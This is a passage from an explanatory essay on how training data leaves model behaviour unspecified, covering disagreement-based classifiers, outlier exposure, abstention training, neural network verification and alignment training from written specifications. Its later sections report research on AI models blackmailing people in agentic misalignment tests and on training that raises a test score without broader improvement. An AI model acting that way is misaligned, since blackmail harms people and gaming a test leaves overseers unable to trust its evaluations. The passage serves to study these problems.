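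DivDis reached over 75% on the digits stacked on cars and trucks. Lee, Yao and Finn also used bird photographs in which every waterbird in the training set appeared over water and every landbird over land. They measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the model handled worst. DivDis scored 82.4%, against 34.8% for two separately trained models and 33.4% for the gradient penalty. The comparison disadvantages the gradient penalty, which used only two models and no unlabelled images. On a set of celebrity faces, when the researchers could tune every method on the worst-handled group, DivDis scored 55.0%, against 81.1% for the best alternative.

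### Choosing one of the models

Disagreement between two models shows that the answer for an input is unspecified, but someone still has to choose that answer. Teney and colleagues note that their photographs of activities could equally well be used to train a classifier of places. The training data doesn't favour the climber over the rock as the basis for classification, so choosing between them requires information from elsewhere.

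Choosing the better head can take very little information. DivDis ranks the unlabelled images by how strongly the heads disagree, and a person labels the top few, usually 16. For the stacked images, a single label was enough. With four labels, DivDis did better on the bird and face photographs than two retraining methods did with 128 labels. A person can also look at which part of an image each head responds to and pick the head that uses the photograph, which takes no new labels.

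A few labels are enough because the search has already reduced the possible completions to two. If neither is the intended function, no label will help. Teney and colleagues cannot guarantee that a collection contains a good model. If the collection is too small, a model may mix the intended feature with a misleading one, and if it is too large, each model may learn only part of the intended rule.

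Disagreement between models can also help detect unfamiliar inputs while a system is running. Pagliardini and colleagues trained groups of four models on five kinds of object, then showed them pictures from other categories. Ordinary groups often gave their answer a probability above 0.9, whereas groups trained with D-BAT mostly gave probabilities below 0.7. Accuracy on familiar objects was only slightly lower with D-BAT, at 91.2% compared with 92%.

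Agreement between two circuits is weaker evidence than disagreement, because they can agree on inputs the designer left open. In the digit table, the two-bit AND gate and the full four-bit test give different outputs for 11, 13 and 15, which shows that those three rows are open. Both output 0 for 10, 12 and 14, although those rows are open too.

### A neutral answer for unfamiliar images

The designers of the 65C02 made every leftover code do nothing, which was practical because only 44 codes were left over. An image classifier has a neutral answer too, which is to give every class the same probability. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, train a model on added examples, called outliers, that belong to none of its classes. *Margin-bounded Confidence Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) writes the objective as

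(average error on ordinary examples) + λ × (average error on outliers),

where the "right" answer for an outlier is 1/k for each of the k classes. With ten classes, that is 10% each. An operator can then reject any input for which no class gets a high probability.

Outlier exposure is tested on different outliers from those used in training, so it depends on the model also giving the neutral answer to kinds of input it was not trained on. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the method significantly improved outlier detection for both images and text.

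Later tests found limits to outlier exposure. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) compares two networks trained on the same ten classes of small photographs, one with outlier exposure and one without. Exposure helped on most test sets containing new kinds of object but not on handwritten digits, probably because they look so unlike photographs. The features that separate familiar images from one set of outliers often fail to separate them from another. *GAFD-CC* (2025) likewise warns that methods that train on added outliers depend on how representative those outliers are and can favour the types seen in training.

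Exposure also lowered the network's accuracy by more than 10% on test images that showed familiar classes under changed conditions. Presumably the network had learned to treat an unusual appearance as a sign of an outlier.

Detection can be harder when the outliers used in training come from the same source as the familiar images. In *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), the familiar images came from 100 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and the training outliers came from 800 other classes. Ordinary outlier exposure accepted 69.17% of the unfamiliar test images when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones. The paper's method reduced this to 63.57%, but it did worse on a score that averages over all thresholds, with 80.78% compared to 85.78% for ordinary outlier exposure.

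### Training a language model to say "I don't know"

A language model's neutral answer is to abstain. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al., 2025) tested leading models on questions that have no proper answer as posed, for example because they rest on a false assumption or leave out necessary facts. Abstention rates ranged from nearly 100% on a set of questions whose answers nobody knows to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Larger models were no better at abstaining.

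More accurate models did not reliably abstain more often. They abstained more on mathematics problems with missing information, but less on questions about events after their training data ended. The training stage that used reinforcement learning to reward answers a program can check made abstention worse, probably because it sometimes rewards a guess but never rewards "I don't know."

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) gives a model a reward, c, for abstaining. A sentence in the prompt indicates how risky a wrong answer is, and c varies from 0.2 to 0.8. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the model does best to abstain whenever its chance of being right is below c. The test set mixes 3,678 unanswerable questions with 4,542 answerable ones, so a model can't score well by always abstaining.

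Training a model to abstain has the same weakness as outlier exposure. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that abstention learned from examples transfers poorly to other subjects and that later fine-tuning can erode it. Developers who want a model to abstain on a new kind of question therefore have to test it on that kind separately.

### Proving a rule for every input in a region

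Property checkers like the one that found ARM's illegal bus size also exist for neural networks. Their standard test case is ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones on how to avoid collisions.

ACAS Xu originally looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware. Engineers trained 45 small networks that could replace the table and together take up less than three megabytes. Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

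The inputs vary continuously, so the networks also give advice for inputs between the points in the table. Earlier certification relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out bad advice for inputs between those simulated. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove that rules hold for whole ranges of inputs.

Their method uses the fact that a ReLU either passes on a positive input unchanged or outputs 0. Suppose a tiny network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), and the rule is that its output never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. If x is positive or 0, the second ReLU gives 0 and the output is x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the first ReLU gives 0 and the output is again x, which is below 0. Simple algebra on these two cases therefore proves the rule for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range.

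An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases. Reluplex avoids most of them by searching for an input that breaks the rule without first deciding what each ReLU does. It uses the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. During the search, it lets a ReLU's output temporarily fail to match its input, then repairs the mismatch. It splits the problem into two cases only after repairing the same ReLU five times. Splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle all the others. The search ends with either an input that breaks the rule or a proof that none exists.

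Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to prove that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" in specified situations where the other aircraft is straight ahead. Another rule limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Reluplex proved this rule for 41 of the 45 networks in about 110 hours of computing, and timed out on the other four. For a different rule, it found an input on which a network's output contradicted the original table, and the engineers planned to retrain that network.

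A network could break a rule without being faulty if the rule was stricter than necessary. One such rule was that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst option when the other aircraft is distant and slow. Of the 36 networks, 35 broke it, but the engineers judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice.

Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic for speed, so Katz and colleagues do not regard its proofs as fully guaranteed.

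### What the tools can prove in 2026

Verification tools have improved greatly since then. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems in less than two minutes each. The tools proved that the rule held in 139 problems and found counterexamples in the other 47.

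The largest network in the competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties for VGG16. Each property concerns changes to one particular image, in some cases to a single pixel and in others to all 150,528 pixel values.

Problems on two small image transformers, each with fewer than 80,000 parameters, were harder. The task was to prove that changing every pixel value by up to 1/255 of its range could not change the model's answer. α,β-CROWN proved this for 123 of 200 images. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but this is weak evidence because the test's designers had removed images with known counterexamples, so a wrong proof would probably go unnoticed. ACT also gave ten incorrect results on other problems.

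Most of the competition's problems required a rule to hold only in small regions around known inputs. For some small control networks, with two to six inputs and at most a few thousand parameters, the rule had to hold over the system's whole range of states. The best tools settled all 12 of these problems, proving the rule in six and finding counterexamples in the other six.

The competition also includes text, but only as small classifiers. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers. Researchers draw a box around the numbers for one sentence and its rewordings, and the classifier should give the same answer everywhere inside the box. The best tools proved this for 418 boxes and found violations in the other 662. A point inside a box need not correspond to any real sentence, so some violations may be unreachable, like the harmless differences that ARM's strict equivalence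 check reported. The proofs don't cover the language model that produced the numbers.

Today's chatbots are far larger than VGG16. A tool would also need the rule written as numerical limits on inputs and outputs, and "do not give dangerous medical advice" is hard to express that way.

### Writing down the intended behaviour

Developers of language models write such rules in prose instead, as in OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Like a chip designer's specification, each document states what the system should do. A logic minimiser's output must match its specification exactly, but these documents affect a model only through training.

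According to Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), the standard approach is to fine-tune a model on examples of behaviour that follow a specification. These examples cover few of the situations in which people will use the model. The researchers therefore added an earlier stage, called model spec midtraining, in which the model trains on artificial documents that discuss the specification. Two models given identical fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on which specification their documents had discussed, because the fine-tuning examples left those values open.

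Li, Wichers and colleagues also used the method to substantially reduce agentic misalignment, which is harmful behaviour by a model carrying out a task on its own. Anthropic found that training a model on ethical dilemmas like those in a test for agentic misalignment improved its score on that test. The training did not change the model's results on a separate set of automated audits that did not resemble the training dilemmas. Developers who trained a model this way would lose a useful test without making the model much safer in general.

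Explaining the reasons worked better. In a test that tempts the model to blackmail someone, training on good responses reduced the rate of blackmail from 22% to 15%, while training on responses that also included ethical deliberation reduced it to 3%, according to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a summary of the company's findings. The responses with deliberation were also longer, which gave the model more text to learn from. Since answer length had misled researchers in one study of emergent misalignment, a comparison with responses of equal length would be stronger evidence that the reasons made the difference.

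Another result is harder to attribute to length. According to Clauday, Anthropic built a set of conversations in which the model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens that imitated the test, in which the model itself faces the dilemma. Anthropic also found that documents about Claude's constitution and fiction about admirable AIs improved behaviour, although neither resembled the test situations.

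OpenAI tested a similar idea with reinforcement learning. Its researchers rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and awareness of risk in realistic situations from health, science, education and other fields. They then tested the models on more than 50 benchmarks outside the training data. The models did better on over 80% of these than models trained with the same amount of compute but without those rewards. Training on health alone also led to broad improvements, which is the reverse of emergent misalignment.

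### Gaps between the added examples

The main objection to adding examples and rules is that there can only be finitely many, so the model must still generalize to inputs they don't cover. Several of these experiments support the objection. Outlier exposure did not help with handwritten digits, D-BAT lost most of its gain when the unlabelled images showed frogs instead of trucks, and training on dilemmas did not improve the audits. Added examples can also do harm, as when clean data strengthened a hidden rule.

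A written rule leaves a further gap, because a model may respond to its wording more than its meaning, as some inoculated models did.

Developers don't have to specify every input, as long as the data they add changes which completion training favours. In CoinRun, moving the coin in a few training levels was enough to change the agent's behaviour in new levels. In the midtraining experiment, the specification documents changed the models' values even though the fine-tuning examples stayed the same. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, a forum post, argues that it matters how far an input lies outside the training distribution, not just whether it does. A broader training set would leave fewer inputs far from anything specified. Emergent misalignment fades with distance from the fine-tuning data, which offers some support for this view.

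The reply is convincing for the average input, but much less so for rare inputs or ones an attacker has searched for. Average performance can be good even when a small region of inputs fails, as it was for the Pentium's divisions. Distance, like simplicity, also needs a stated measure. A person might find it easy to recognise a handwritten digit as out of place among photographs of animals and vehicles, but training the classifier with outliers did not make it any better at detecting the digit.

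A proof over a region covers every input between the examples, but only for a rule that engineers can state in numbers and a network that the tools can handle. For language models, developers have to rely on tests, and Anthropic's audits could reveal the gap only because training had not included cases like those in the audits. If developers respond to a failed audit by training on similar cases, they need a new audit to find out whether the improvement extends beyond those cases.
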